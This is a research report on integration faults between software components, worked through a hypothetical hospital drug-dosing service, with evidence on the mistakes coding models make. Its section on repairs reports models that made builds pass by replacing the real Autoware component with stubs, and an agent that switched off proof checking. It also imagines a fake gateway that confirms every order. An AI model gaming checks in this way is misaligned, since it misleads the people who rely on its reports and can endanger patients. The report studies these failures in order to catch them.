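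| Management | 39 (32%) | Settings that a system ignored (12), settings that were wrong for that combination of systems (10), settings that a system overrode (6), settings that broke the connecting code (2), monitoring problems (9) |
| Control | 20 (17%) | Breaking the other system's rules for an operation (13), different views of the current state (5), features missing from some versions or modes (2) |

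Half the failures involved data, mostly its basic properties, such as names, types and table layout. Tables caused 35 of the 61 data failures. Simple key-value pairs caused none, though systems that need structured data can't always use them.

One of the seven cases of special values is the compressed HDFS file whose size of −1 made a Spark job fail. Spark's developers fixed this by lowering the minimum size their check accepts from 0 to −1, but any other program that expected a real file size could still fail in the same way.

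Flink repeated its requests because it was written on the wrong assumption that YARN would supply containers, which are slices of a cluster's computing resources, within 500 milliseconds. Each repeat requested every container that Flink had not yet received, plus whatever it needed next. If Flink needs three containers and adds one to each request, it requests 1, then 2, then 3, so YARN receives requests for 6 in total. In the reported case, the total passed 4,000. Flink's developers made the 500-millisecond figure adjustable in May 2019, but they didn't rewrite the code to work without an immediate answer until November.

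A third case involves configuration. YARN can run with different schedulers, which take container size from different settings. Flink read the settings for one scheduler while YARN was using another, so Flink could not get the resources it needed, even though each setting was valid by itself. In 18 of the 30 configuration failures, a system silently ignored or overrode a setting that somebody had chosen.

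Whether anyone notices a failure matters as much as its cause. A loud failure, such as a crash on first use, is obvious at once. A silent failure produces a wrong result or removes a protection without raising an error. In one of the monitoring failures, for example, Spark reported success for YARN jobs that had failed. Of the 120 failures, 89 were crashes, hangs or jobs that failed to start or finish. Tang and colleagues see this as good news for testing, because a test that triggers the interaction would reveal the problem. They also warn that people are more likely to notice and report a crash than a silent failure, so the true proportion of silent failures is probably higher.

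Developers merged code fixes for 115 of the failures. In 46 cases they only added a check or improved error handling, without changing the interaction. They made 68 of the fixes in connectors, which are modules that each handle one outside system. Tang and colleagues report that connectors make up less than 5% of the code.

The researchers selected only interaction failures, and fixes for those were always likely to be in the code that interacts, so this result does not supply the missing evidence that defects are concentrated in glue code. Comparing defect densities would require counting every defect in the connectors and in the rest of the code.

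### Fifteen discrepancies from a simple test

Tang and colleagues also tested whether Spark and Hive still disagreed about data after years of fixes. Their method was to write a value through one interface and read it back through the same interface or a different one. They used three interfaces, three file formats and 422 test values, of which 210 were valid and 212 were invalid. They checked three things:

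- A valid value should come back unchanged.
- The system should reject an invalid value, or correct it and report the correction.
- Every interface and file format should give the same result.

The test exposed 15 new discrepancies. In one, a program could write small whole numbers in a certain format but could not read them back, because the format had changed them to a larger number type and nothing reversed the change. In another, a decimal number with too many digits caused an error through one interface and silently became an empty value through another.

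The researchers reported 13 of the discrepancies. By the time they wrote the paper, developers had acknowledged nine and confirmed two of those as bugs. Changing a setting from its default resolved eight of the 15, but Spark's SQL interface alone has more than 350 settings. Whether a discrepancy counts as a bug matters less to someone connecting the systems. If a dose has too many decimal places and turns into an empty value, the hospital has a problem even if Spark's developers don't consider it a bug.

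### Correct parts, wrong connections

Most of the failures Tang and colleagues collected were easy to notice, but security failures often go unnoticed because a program with a missing check works normally until someone attacks it.

SSL, since replaced by TLS, is a protocol that encrypts internet connections and lets a program verify which server it has reached. The program must check that a trusted authority issued the server's certificate and that the certificate names the right server. If it skips the name check, an attacker who can redirect its traffic can present a valid certificate for another website and read everything the program sends.

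In *The Most Dangerous Code in the World* (2012), Georgiev, Iyengar and colleagues tested these checks in software other than web browsers. They redirected each program to their own server, which offered three certificates that a program should refuse. Two were self-signed, meaning no authority had vouched for them, and the third was a valid certificate for an unrelated domain. The programs with broken checks included Chase's Android banking app and payment software from Amazon and PayPal. The SSL libraries themselves were mostly correct. The checks usually failed because developers had misunderstood the libraries' options and return values.

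The best-known example involves two similarly named options in libcurl, the library form of curl. VERIFYPEER controls the check on the certificate's issuing authority and takes true or false. VERIFYHOST controls the check on the server's name and takes a number. The default, 2, compares the name in the certificate with the name of the server. At the time, 1 checked only that the certificate contained some name. Amazon's developers set both options to "true", evidently to make the connection secure. For VERIFYHOST, "true" silently became 1, which turned off the name comparison that would have protected the program if they had left the option at its default.

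PayPal's case is worse in a way, because its developers were trying to fix a known problem. An earlier version of one of its payment packages switched off both checks. The April 2012 version set both to "true", and so still accepted a certificate with the wrong name. A reviewer who didn't know libcurl would almost certainly have approved the change.

Lynx, a text-only web browser, mishandled a return value from the GnuTLS library. The library's certificate-checking function returns a negative number for some errors, but for others, including an untrusted issuer, it returns 0 and records the error elsewhere. Lynx checked for the recorded error only when the number was negative, so neither of its two identical tests for an unknown issuer could run when the issuer was unknown.

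Georgiev and colleagues blamed the design of the interfaces, calling libcurl's "almost perversely bad". Stenberg (2012) replied in a mailing-list message that the criticism seemed to rest on a single option with three values, and complained that they had written a paper instead of sending a patch or a bug report. The project did change the option. According to curl's documentation, versions 7.28.1 to 7.65.3 return an error for the value 1 and leave the option unchanged, while versions from 7.66.0 treat 1 the same as 2. The same line of glue code has therefore had three different effects, depending on the installed version of libcurl.

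A program may also pass along a number in the wrong units without any sign of trouble, because the number looks ordinary, like a weight of 154 in the hospital's database. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 after a mismatch that Tang and colleagues call a classic failure of this kind. NASA worked in metric units, while Lockheed Martin, which built the spacecraft, worked in US customary units.

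### A checklist of seam faults

These cases suggest six groups of questions to ask about every seam.

| Type of fault | Questions | Known case |
|---|---|---|
| Data meaning | What are the units? Which values stand for "missing", "unknown" or "error"? What does each identifier refer to? | The quota system took a monitor's 0 for a real load |
| Order and timing | Does an answer mean that the work is finished, or only that the request arrived? How long can it take? Which side must be ready first? | HBase assumed that HDFS was ready while HDFS was in a restricted "safe mode" |
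| Errors and retries | How does each side report every kind of failure? What happens if a request arrives twice? | Lynx ignored errors that came with a return value of 0 |
| Configuration | Which setting applies if both sides have one? Does a value change when it passes from one side to the other? | "True" became 1 in libcurl |
| Permissions | Whose identity does a request carry? Which side checks what that person may do? | Spark ignored the login settings for its connection to Hive |
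| Versions | Which versions have people run together? Do they support the same features and give each value the same meaning? | Spark called a YARN function that was not available in every mode |

The groups overlap. Flink's repeated requests could go under timing or retries, and Spark's ignored login settings are both a configuration fault and a permissions fault. It doesn't matter which row a fault goes in, as long as somebody writes it down. The evidence is also uneven. Tang and colleagues found many data and configuration failures but give few examples of permission failures. Permission faults may be rare, or people may not notice them.

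A checklist based on human mistakes may also miss some that AI models make, such as calling a function that doesn't exist. The next section covers those.

### The hospital's seam inventory

To apply the checklist, the approver needs a list of seams. The simplest way to get one is to follow a single order through the service. A nurse logs in and opens a patient's record. The glue reads the patient's weight from the database and sends it to the calculator with the drug code. The glue then converts the calculated dose into the gateway's unit and sends the order to the pump at the patient's bed. When the gateway confirms the order, the glue saves it in the patient's record.

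The four components could form six pairs, and this order connects every pair except the login provider and the calculator. Five interfaces and six types of fault give 30 combinations to consider. Some will be empty, and the approver should write down why, so that a later reviewer can tell them from combinations that nobody considered.

Part of the resulting inventory might look like this:

| Seam | Type | Possible fault | What staff would notice at the time |
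|---|---|---|---|
| Login – database | Permissions | The glue uses its own account, so a nurse can open any patient's record | Nothing |
| Login – database | Order and timing | The login expires while the nurse fills in the order, and the glue carries on with the saved identity | Nothing |
| Database – calculator | Data meaning | The database stores pounds | Nothing, unless someone recognises the dose as too high |
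| Database – calculator | Data meaning | The glue passes on −1 for a missing weight | A rejected order, if the gateway refuses negative amounts |
| Database – calculator | Order and timing | Someone corrects the weight after the glue has read it | Nothing |
| Database – calculator | Versions | After an update, the database uses 0 for a missing weight, and the glue still checks for −1 | An order for 0 mg |
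| Calculator – gateway | Data meaning | The gateway expects millilitres, and the glue uses the wrong concentration to convert the dose | Nothing |
| Calculator – gateway | Errors and retries | The gateway is slow, the glue sends the order again, and the pump delivers it twice | Nothing |
| Calculator – gateway | Configuration | The glue stops waiting after 5 seconds, but the gateway keeps trying for 30 | An error message, although the pump then delivers the drug |
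| Database – gateway | Data meaning | The patient has moved, but the record still has the old bed number | Nothing |
| Database – gateway | Errors and retries | The pump accepts the order, but the glue fails to save it in the record | No order in the record |
| Login – gateway | Permissions | The gateway accepts every order from the service, including a nurse's order for a drug that only a doctor may prescribe | Nothing |

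In eight of the 12 rows, staff would probably notice nothing at the time. The example is invented, so the proportion isn't evidence, but the column is worth filling in because it shows which faults the hospital can't expect complaints to reveal. The inventory leaves out faults that would stop the service the first time anyone ran it, such as a call with too few inputs.

Several rows need facts that aren't in the code. For instance, somebody has to find out how quickly the wards update a bed number when a patient moves and which concentrations of each drug the pharmacy supplies. For each row, the approver should record what each side assumes and where that information came from. If the agent inferred an assumption from a variable name, someone still has to check it.

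The approver should also look at how the rows combine. The gateway's audit assumes that a repeated request carries the same order number as the original, which lets the gateway discard the copy. Suppose the glue meets this condition, but the gateway is slow one evening. The glue stops waiting after 5 seconds, and the nurse sees an error message and enters the order again. The glue treats this as a new order and gives it a new number, so the gateway does not discard it. Both orders reach the pump and the patient gets a double dose, even though the gateway, the glue and the nurse have each followed their instructions.

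## Knowing the mistakes AI models make when they connect components

Language models make many of the mistakes that human programmers make, and some of their own. The approver wants to know which of these mistakes are likely to remain in the 1,200 lines of glue code when the agent reports that it has finished.

Whether a coding agent corrects a mistake depends a lot on whether the failure is loud or silent. An agent that can run a compiler gets an error message for a loud failure and can try again, but it has no reason to retry after a silent one. Most published counts of these mistakes come from models that are older or smaller than those in use in late 2026. The researchers often allowed only one attempt and no tools, so their figures for loud failures are probably too high for a current agent.

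### Imports and calls that fail at once

A Python program has to import a library before using it, often by naming the exact place inside the library where a function or class is. In *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code*, Majdoub and colleagues had models including Mistral and DeepSeek write 100 Python files, then checked the imports by hand. They found 228 errors, and 84 of the files had at least one.

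| Error | Number | Example | When the program runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong path to something that exists | 93 (41%) | Looking for ChatOpenAI in a module of LangChain that no longer contains it | It stops at the import |
| Missing import | 79 (35%) | Using AutoGen without importing it | It stops at the first line that needs the library |
| Invented library or class | 28 (12%) | OpenAIGym, which isn't in OpenAI's library | It stops at the import |
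| Outdated import | 17 (7%) | An older way of calling OpenAI's library | It may stop, depending on the installed version |
| Unused import | 11 (5%) | A library that the program never uses | Usually nothing |

Most of these mistakes cause obvious errors, but a missing import can stay hidden for a long time. Python raises an error only when it runs a line that uses the library. If that line is in the code that handles a timeout from the pump gateway, the service could run for weeks and then crash at the first timeout.

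The figure of 84 files overstates the problem for ordinary libraries. The tasks used LangChain, AutoGen and CrewAI, toolkits for building programs around language models. Their developers reorganise them often, so a model that learned from last year's code writes imports that no longer work. Majdoub and colleagues chose the toolkits partly for this reason, and they warn that more stable libraries may give different results. The hospital's database library probably changes less. A model could make more mistakes with the hospital's pump gateway, because it may never have seen any code that uses it.

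Giving a model current documentation and checking its code reduces library errors. In a second test, with 300 tasks and five models, the researchers measured the effect of their system for doing both. Library errors fell from 302 to 137 for Mistral and from 168 to 104 for GPT-5. For GPT-5, the system prevented most of the invented libraries (28 fell to 11) but few of the wrong paths (35 fell to 31). The share of GPT-5's files counted as correct rose only from 81% to 85%. The researchers counted a file as correct if it compiled and met the library's requirements, even if the program did the wrong job.

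A model can also ignore documentation included in its prompt. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) examines 195 cases in which a model didn't adopt a change to an API (the set of calls that a component offers to other code), even though the prompt described the change. In 82 of them, the model wrote code as if the description weren't there. GPT-4o-mini, for example, was given a description of a new function called unique_values but used the name for a variable. When an update had modified an existing function, models most often failed by calling the right function but ignoring the changes to its parameters.

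Models can even invent functions and data fields that don't exist in code they have just read. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, Ministral3-14B and Qwen3-Coder-30B on 212 real tasks from eight C projects, and gave them the file to change for each task. One task was to write a function that returns the number of elements in an object. GPT-4o and Ministral3 called a nonexistent function, and Qwen3-Coder used a nonexistent data field. None of the three versions compiled.

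The human programmer's version compiled but had a less obvious fault. It returned −1 if its input wasn't an object, although the description specified 0. Because the function's result type can't hold negative numbers, a caller on most computers would receive 4,294,967,295. All three models followed the description on this point.

*Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) reports the largest count, covering 86,726 faulty programs that seven models, including GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and gpt-oss-120b, wrote for programming-contest problems. All seven models made simple mistakes such as leaving out imports or using undeclared variables. The researchers counted only programs that failed to compile or hit an error while running. They left out programs with wrong answers because explaining a wrong answer requires judging what the program was supposed to do. Other researchers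 face the same difficulty, so published lists of AI mistakes probably include too few that produce wrong results without causing an error.

### Repairs that remove the real component

Giving a model the compiler's error messages usually leads to code that compiles. But Haque, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-Assisted Dynamic Threat Analysis for Attacker-Reachable Software Weaknesses in Autonomous Vehicles* that the code doesn't always use the intended component. They had two fairly small models, codestral:22b and gpt-oss:20b, write test programs for Autoware, an open-source system for self-driving cars. Each program had to call a particular part of Autoware and feed it unusual inputs.

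Of 2,960 programs, 2,259 failed to compile at first. Only 81 of those failures were syntax errors. In 1,817 cases, the program left out a file that describes another package's functions, or looked for Autoware's source code in the wrong place. The models could write C++, but they often failed to connect the packages correctly. Programs compiled much more often when the models were given the surrounding code. For gpt-oss, 64% compiled at the first attempt with that code, compared with 24% without it.

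The researchers then gave the compiler's messages back to the model for up to three rounds. The share of the 740 programs gpt-oss had written with the surrounding code that compiled rose from 64% to 100%, but the model had often achieved this by deleting the reference to Autoware and writing a stub, a simple stand-in with the same name. The build tools could not connect 451 of the programs to Autoware, and many of those that did run were testing the model's own stubs. The test programs crashed 37 times, always inside a stub.

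In the hospital, an agent that can't load the gateway's library might write its own "gateway" that returns "confirmed" for every order. The code would compile and the service would record each order as accepted, but no pump would start. The rules forbid the agent to write replacements for vetted components, but somebody has to check that it hasn't. Haque and colleagues recommend checking that the program executes the intended functions when it runs.

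A stronger model would probably get more of the connections right, but it might still take a shortcut when stuck, like the agent in Philipp's project that switched off proof checking for code it couldn't prove.

### Calls that run and do the wrong thing

In *Identifying and Mitigating API Misuse in Large Language Models* (2025), Zhuo, He and colleagues removed either a function's name or its parameters from existing Python and Java code and asked StarCoder-7B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and the 2024 version of GitHub Copilot to fill the gap. They then inspected a sample of the answers that differed from the original code. The table shows their results for Copilot in Python.

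| Problem | Function names | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Invented something | 33% | 25% |
| Chose something real that does a different job | 25% | 6% |
| Left something out | 8% | 29% |
| Added something unnecessary | 7% | 12% |
| Acceptable after all | 27% | 28% |

An invented name usually causes an obvious error, but a real function that does a different job may run without one. In one example, the program needed the length of a vector, and the model chose a function that makes each number in the vector positive. For the vector (3, −4), the right function returns 5 and the chosen one returns (3, 4). Leaving out a parameter causes an error in some functions, but many others silently use a default value. Zhuo and colleagues also mention calls in the wrong order as a typical error, but a test with one gap at a time can't measure how often that happens.

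People who use AI-written code often run into these less obvious problems. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026), which draws on code repositories, conversations with AI models and interviews with developers, lists 36 cases of the wrong API, 32 of wrong parameters and 18 of missing imports. Models may get parameters wrong because they mix up the conventions of libraries that do similar jobs. The count of missing imports may be low only because developers fix them in seconds and never mention them.

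Newer models still misuse security functions. *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes* (2026) reports on 1,080 Java programs that each of two models wrote from only a task description. GPT-5.5 produced 1,019 valid programs, and 373 of those (36.6%) contained at least one misuse that the researchers detected. Its valid programs with a misuse outnumbered its invalid programs by about six to one. Llama-3.3-70B misused security functions more often, in 58.5% of its valid programs. Those included every valid program it wrote to check a server's certificate or name, the same checks that Amazon's and PayPal's developers had broken by accident.

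### Services that ignore part of a request

Sometimes glue code makes a small mistake and the component it calls hides it. In *SilentProbe*, Ye and Dang (2026) sent four requests to a commercial search service, changing only how they wrote the filters. The service expects the abbreviation "vp" for vice presidents and a comma in a range of company sizes, so only the first request was correct.

| Seniority | Number of employees | Results |
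|---|---|---|
| vp | 51,200 | 28,417 |
| vice_president | 51,200 | 0 |
| vp | 51-200 | 160,884 |
| vp | Left out | 160,884 |

With a hyphen in place of the comma, the service ignored the company size and returned more than five times as many results. All four responses carried a success code. A programmer who received 0 results could easily conclude that no one matched.

In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) found that 11 of 15 public research databases silently accept at least one plausible mistake of this kind. The worst wrong count was 691 times too large. They then built a catalogue of 400 records with deliberate faults and asked agents to count the records that met certain conditions. When a fault was active, three GPT-5.6 models gave a wrong number in 70.2% of runs, and seven open models did so in 74.0%.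 The agents queried the catalogue directly rather than writing glue code, but glue code that sent the same queries would receive the same wrong numbers.

A single response contains no sign that its count is wrong, so the researchers checked each count with extra queries. Suppose a database has 400 patients, 40 of them on ward 3. A query for ward 3 returns 40, a query for everyone not on ward 3 returns 360, and the two add up to 400. If the database ignores the ward filter, both queries return 400 and the sum is 800.

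The open models made little use of this evidence. When warned that a count had failed the check, they still gave a wrong number in 70.1% of runs. Telling them they could answer "cannot be determined" reduced this to 18.2%, though the rate for individual models ranged from 0% to 59%. When the program running the agent withheld the suspect number, 1.7% of answers were wrong. This agrees with Nadeau's experience that limits work better when enforced by software than when requested in a prompt.

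### Patches that pass the tests

Agents often treat passing tests as a sign that the work is done. The best evidence on how far to trust passing tests comes from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source projects in which a model's patch has to pass the project's tests. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) summarises two earlier checks. A manual review of 251 patches written by an agent using GPT-4 found that 12.75% passed the tests but were wrong. A study of three systems found that, on average, 7.8% of the patches that seemed to work were wrong.

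*SWE-ABS* (2026) describes stronger tests for 500 of these problems and an analysis of 100 patches that passed the original tests but failed the new ones. The logic was wrong in 47 of these patches, and another 35 handled the main case but missed unusual ones. For 53 of the 500 problems, the new tests required details specific to the official solution, so they could reject a correct patch.

These patches mostly fix faults inside a program, so the percentages don't carry over to glue code. But glue code can be incomplete in the same way as some of the fixes. For example, glue code that handles a missing weight recorded as −1 but not one recorded as 0 would pass any test that tries only −1.

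### Contracts across several functions

Passing a value through several functions is harder than getting one call right, because each function's output has to meet the next one's requirements. *Local Success Does Not Compose* (Xu, Li et al., 2026) introduces DafnyCOMP, a benchmark that tests whether models can describe these dependencies. It uses Dafny, a programming language in which a function can have a contract stating what it requires and what it guarantees. Dafny's built-in verifier tries to prove that each function keeps its guarantees and that every call meets the called function's requirements.

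The researchers took programs that the verifier had accepted and deleted the contracts but left the code. The model had to write the missing contracts, and it succeeded only if the verifier accepted the whole program. The benchmark has 400 programs of two to five functions each. In 300 of them, the functions form a chain in which each function's output is the next one's input. The other 100 have more complicated connections.

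Models had scored more than 58% on earlier single-function benchmarks. On the chains, the best model succeeded on 2% of programs when given eight attempts at each, and most models scored below 1%.

Xu and colleagues identify three recurring problems. The first is what they call specification fragility, where a small gap in one contract makes the proof fail elsewhere. The 2025 version of *Local Success Does Not Compose* gives the example of a function that adds up a number's digits. Its result can never be negative, but the model left this out of the contract. The next function in the chain required a number of at least 0, so the verifier rejected the program even though its code was correct.

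The second problem is a mismatch between the code and the claims about it. One model's output required the verifier to confirm that 0 is at least 1. The third problem is that models fail to carry an argument through many steps. For example, a model may give a property that is true when a loop starts but not after the first iteration.

Longer programs give a model more chances to fail, so some of the drop from 58% to 2% is just compounding. If a model succeeded on each function with a probability of 0.58, independently of the others, it would succeed on a chain of *n* functions with a probability of 0.58ⁿ. The programs in the 2025 version have 3.2 functions on average:

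0.58^3.2 ≈ 0.17

With compounding alone, the expected success rate would therefore be about 17%, more than eight times the best result. It would be nearly 7% even if every chain had five functions. To get 2% with 3.2 functions, a model would have to succeed on only about 29% of individual functions.

The whole remaining gap can't be attributed to the connections, because the earlier benchmarks set a different task. *DafnyBench* (2024), one of the main ones, leaves the contracts in place and has models add hints that help the verifier complete its proof. Dafny can verify 26.9% of those programs without any hints. The functions in DafnyCOMP are also harder than average, since the researchers kept only those with fairly complex logic.

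The scores also come from different models. The 67.8% that the 2025 version gives for DafnyBench is Claude 3 Opus's result from the 2024 paper. That model isn't among the 13 that the 2025 version tested on chains, which included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since done much better on DafnyBench, with the best single model scoring about 89% in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026). At that rate, compounding alone would give about 69% on an average chain, so the 2% from older models is weak evidence of what a current one would score.

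The way the researchers built the benchmark also makes the low scores look less fundamental. They used Claude Sonnet 4 to translate 1,200 Python programs into Dafny, one piece at a time, with up to ten rounds of verifier feedback. This produced 564 verified programs with contracts. The model wrote both the code and the contracts, which gave it more freedom than the benchmark allows. Still, with verifier feedback, it succeeded almost half the time on the kind of program that models almost never completed without it.

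Components can connect correctly even when a contract is missing. The function that adds up digits, for example, would work perfectly in the finished program. DafnyCOMP measures whether a model can write down what each part must guarantee to the next, not how often glue code is defective, so its results matter most to a team that wants a model to write its contracts.

### Which mistakes have become rarer

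Three of these studies tested weaker and stronger models on the same tasks, which gives a rough idea of what improves as models do.

| Mistake | Weaker models | Stronger models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong import paths in 300 tasks | 103 (Llama 3) | 35 (GPT-5) | −66% |
| Outdated libraries in 300 tasks | 91 (Llama 3) | 49 (GPT-5) | −46% |
| Invented libraries in 300 tasks | 48 (Llama 3) | 28 (GPT-5) | −42% |
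| Valid Java programs that misuse a security function | 58.5% (Llama-3.3-70B) | 36.6% (GPT-5.5) | −37% |
| Wrong counts when a service has a silent fault | 74.0% (seven open models) | 70.2% (three GPT-5.6 models) | −5% |

The loud mistakes in the first three rows fell the most. GPT-5 couldn't run the code when it made the remaining ones, and an agent with a Python interpreter should catch nearly all of them. The last row barely changed, probably because even a better model can't tell from a normal-looking response that a service has ignored a filter. The rows come from different tasks and pairs of models, so the exact differences don't mean much.

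Few researchers have tested agents on systems made of several services, which are small programs that call one another. In *Can AI Agents Generate Microservices?*, Adnan, Esposito and colleagues (2026) removed one service at a time from four such systems and had an agent write a replacement. The agents were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, Codex with GPT-5, and Qwen Code with Qwen3-Coder. When the agents worked from the requirements alone, their services passed 81–98% of the integration tests, which check how services work together. When the agents worked inside the existing system, their services passed 50–76% of the unit tests, which check the parts of one service separately.

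Adnan and colleagues take the first result as a sign that the agents follow contracts between services well. That is encouraging for the restriction, because the hospital's agent has to connect to existing services. The two sets of tests measure different things, so the lower result doesn't show that existing systems are harder. Unit tests refer to a program's internal parts by name, so a replacement with a different internal structure can fail them and still work for the other services.

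A more recent benchmark, *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026), tested coding agents on 65 tasks in seven such systems. Each task was to make the whole system faster without breaking it. The most common failure was a change that worked correctly and followed all the rules but didn't make the system faster. The agents had trouble finding which service was slowing down the others. Whether the goal is speed or correctness, an agent can make a sensible change to one part and miss its effect on the rest.

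### New rows for the hospital's inventory

The approver can add the mistakes models tend to make, focusing on those an agent wouldn't notice while writing and running the code.

| Seam | Possible fault | What staff would notice at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator – gateway | The agent couldn't load the gateway's library and wrote a stand-in that confirms every order | A pump that doesn't start |
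| Calculator – gateway | The gateway's new version accepts an order number as an optional parameter, and the glue leaves it out | Nothing, until the glue repeats a request and the patient gets two doses |
| Database – gateway | The code that handles a failed save uses a library that the glue never imports | A crash the first time a save fails |
| Login – database | The agent chose a function that reads who a login belongs to but doesn't check whether it has expired | Nothing |
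| Database – calculator | The glue misspells the filter for the most recent weight, and the database ignores it | Nothing |

In the last row, suppose the database returns the patient's oldest weight. A child who weighed 12 kilograms at the first visit and now weighs 20 would get 24 milligrams of the invented drug instead of 40. The weight is in kilograms, between 0.5 and 300, and belongs to the right patient, so it meets every condition on weight in the approver's list for the calculator, but the list doesn't require the weight to be recent.

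## Judging whether the restriction lowers risk or only moves it

Nearly all the faults in the hospital's inventory are in the connections, because that is where the approver looked. Nearly all the defects in a complete count would probably be there too, since auditors have already removed many of those inside the four components. Someone reading that count could easily conclude that the restriction has only moved the risk into the glue code.

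Removing defects from the components raises the glue code's share of the remaining defects, even if the glue doesn't change. The restriction makes the service worse only if the glue gains more defects than the components lose, or if glue defects do so much more harm that a few extra ones outweigh those removed from the components.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an agent working without the restriction writes 9,000 lines of component code and 1,000 lines of glue. With the restriction, it uses 9,000 lines of vetted code and writes 1,200 lines of glue. The extra 200 lines are conversions it has to write because it can't change the components to suit the service.

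| Version | Defects in components | Defects in glue | Total | Share in glue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 9,000 lines at 5 per thousand = 45 | 1,000 lines at 20 per thousand = 20 | 65 | 31% |
| Restricted | 9,000 lines at 0.2 per thousand = 1.8 | 1,200 lines at 20 per thousand = 24 | 25.8 | 93% |

The glue's share triples while the total falls by 60%.

The restriction could still lose its advantage if the agent made more mistakes per line when connecting components it didn't write. If *d* is the number of defects per thousand lines of restricted glue, the two totals are equal when

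1.8 + 1.2*d* = 65, so *d* ≈ 53

That is one defect every 19 lines, compared with one every 50 lines in the table.

Glue defects could also do more harm. Let *c* be the harm from an average glue defect, measured in average component defects. The total harm is equal when

45 + 20*c* = 1.8 + 24*c*, so *c* = 10.8

The restriction removes 43.2 component defects and adds four glue defects, so it lowers total harm unless the added glue defects are, on average, at least 10.8 times as harmful as the component defects it removes.

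Either change alone has to be large, but they can happen together. Combining the two equations gives *d* = 16.7 + 36/*c*.

| Harm from a glue defect, in component defects | Glue density at which the restriction stops paying |
|---|---|
| 1 | 53 per thousand lines |
| 2 | 35 |
| 5 | 24 |
| 10.8 | 20 |
| 20 | 18 |

If a glue defect does five times the harm, the restriction no longer lowers risk after a small rise in density, from 20 to 24. Estimates of *c* are hard to find. Perry and Stieg's figures imply that an interface fault took about 1.3 times as much effort to repair as any other fault, but repair effort is a poor guide to harm. For example, the repeated pump order could kill someone, even though a programmer could fix it in an hour.

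### What the agent would have written otherwise

The example also assumes that an unrestricted agent would write all 9,000 lines of component code itself. Agents rarely do this, because they use existing libraries without being told to. In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) had two agents each build the same web application six times. Claude Code used a well-known library to protect passwords every time, and Codex used functions that come with the programming language.

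If an unrestricted agent already uses good components for most of the work, the restriction has less to improve. Suppose the agent would write only *x* thousand of the 9,000 lines itself and take the rest from libraries as reliable as the vetted ones. The two versions then have the same number of defects when

5*x* + 0.2(9 − *x*) + 20 = 25.8, so *x* ≈ 0.83

The restriction reduces the number of defects only if vetted components replace more than about 830 lines of code that the agent would otherwise have written. Below that, the extra 200 lines of glue code add more defects than the vetted components avoid.

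The restriction does prevent some insecure code, though. Codex wrote its own code for login tokens in two of the six sessions. One version compared signatures in a way that could, in theory, leak information through timing. It also didn't check which signing method a token specified, so it had no defence against a known attack. An agent that has to use the hospital's login provider can't make those mistakes.

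Vetted components may also be much larger than the code they replace, because they serve many different users. At 0.2 defects per thousand lines, 205,000 lines of vetted code would contain 41 defects, enough to bring the restricted total up to 65. The curl library alone has about 178,000 lines, so 205,000 isn't unusual. Most of the 41 defects would be in functions the service never uses, so the approver should count only the code that the service can reach.

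### The closest experiment

Researchers don't seem to have published a controlled comparison in which the same agent builds the same systems with and without a restriction to vetted components. The closest is an experiment in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, 2026). Claude Code and Codex each built 100 small web applications twice, once from a plain description and once with an added paragraph of security requirements. The requirements included protections such as hashed passwords and secure cookies but didn't name any packages. Andročec then ran the same scanners on all 400 applications.

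| | Without the paragraph | With the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| All findings | 4,019 | 2,702 |
| High-severity findings in the application's own code | 103 | 54 |
| High-severity warnings about outside packages | 198 | 344 |
| Packages declared per application, Claude Code | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| Packages declared per application, Codex | 3.0 | 6.5 |

The agents met the new requirements largely by installing packages, and the serious findings moved from the agents' code into those components, the opposite of what critics of the restriction fear. Andročec writes that the paragraph "relocates risk rather than creating it". Total findings fell by a third, but high-severity findings rose by about a third, from 301 to 398. Whether risk went down therefore depends on how heavily serious findings are weighted, as in the worked example.

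The number of high-severity warnings per package didn't rise, but the agents used more packages, including some that the applications didn't need. In 38 pairs of applications where nobody has an account or logs in, the agents included a login or session package in 36 of the versions written with the security paragraph and 17 of those written without it.

In the Node.js applications, three packages accounted for all the high-severity warnings that appeared only with the security paragraph. Sixty-seven applications used at least one package of this kind and averaged 5.1 high-severity warnings each. Another 12 used only alternatives that do the same jobs, and had none. Andročec made this comparison after seeing the data, and the group of 12 is small, but the result supports giving agents a list of approved packages instead of letting them choose.

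Nobody confirmed that an attacker could exploit any of the findings, and a package warning may concern code that the application never runs. Scanners can also miss faults in the connections between components. Four kinds of code and package scanners found nothing in any of Ong and Vikati's 12 applications, although some of them failed more than a third of the tests of their stated requirements.

Andročec suggests a follow-up in which agents must provide the same protections without adding packages. That would separate the effect of the security instructions from the effect of the packages, but it wouldn't test the effect of a list of vetted components. To test that, researchers would have to let one group of agents choose any components and limit another group to approved ones, then have people confirm each defect and record where it was.

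### Whole classes of flaw that disappear

The best argument for the restriction is that some components make certain mistakes harmless. The security company Tenzai had five coding agents each build the same three web applications. SecurityWeek's *Vibe Coding Tested* reports 69 vulnerabilities in the 15 applications, but none was an exploitable case of SQL injection or cross-site scripting, which have been among the most common flaws in web applications for decades. In SQL injection, an attacker types part of a database command into a form and the program runs it. In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a web page to run code in another visitor's browser.

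Tenzai's abstract for a talk at AppSec Day Israel (2026) counts 70 vulnerabilities and explains why none were SQL injection or cross-site scripting. For database queries, the agents used a standard method that separates commands from user input. For web pages, their code often didn't clean up user input at all, but the framework that displayed the pages made this harmless, which is what one would hope for from a vetted component. Models still produce cross-site scripting flaws without that protection. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) reports that cross-site scripting stayed at the maximum level in both sizes of Qwen model it tested.

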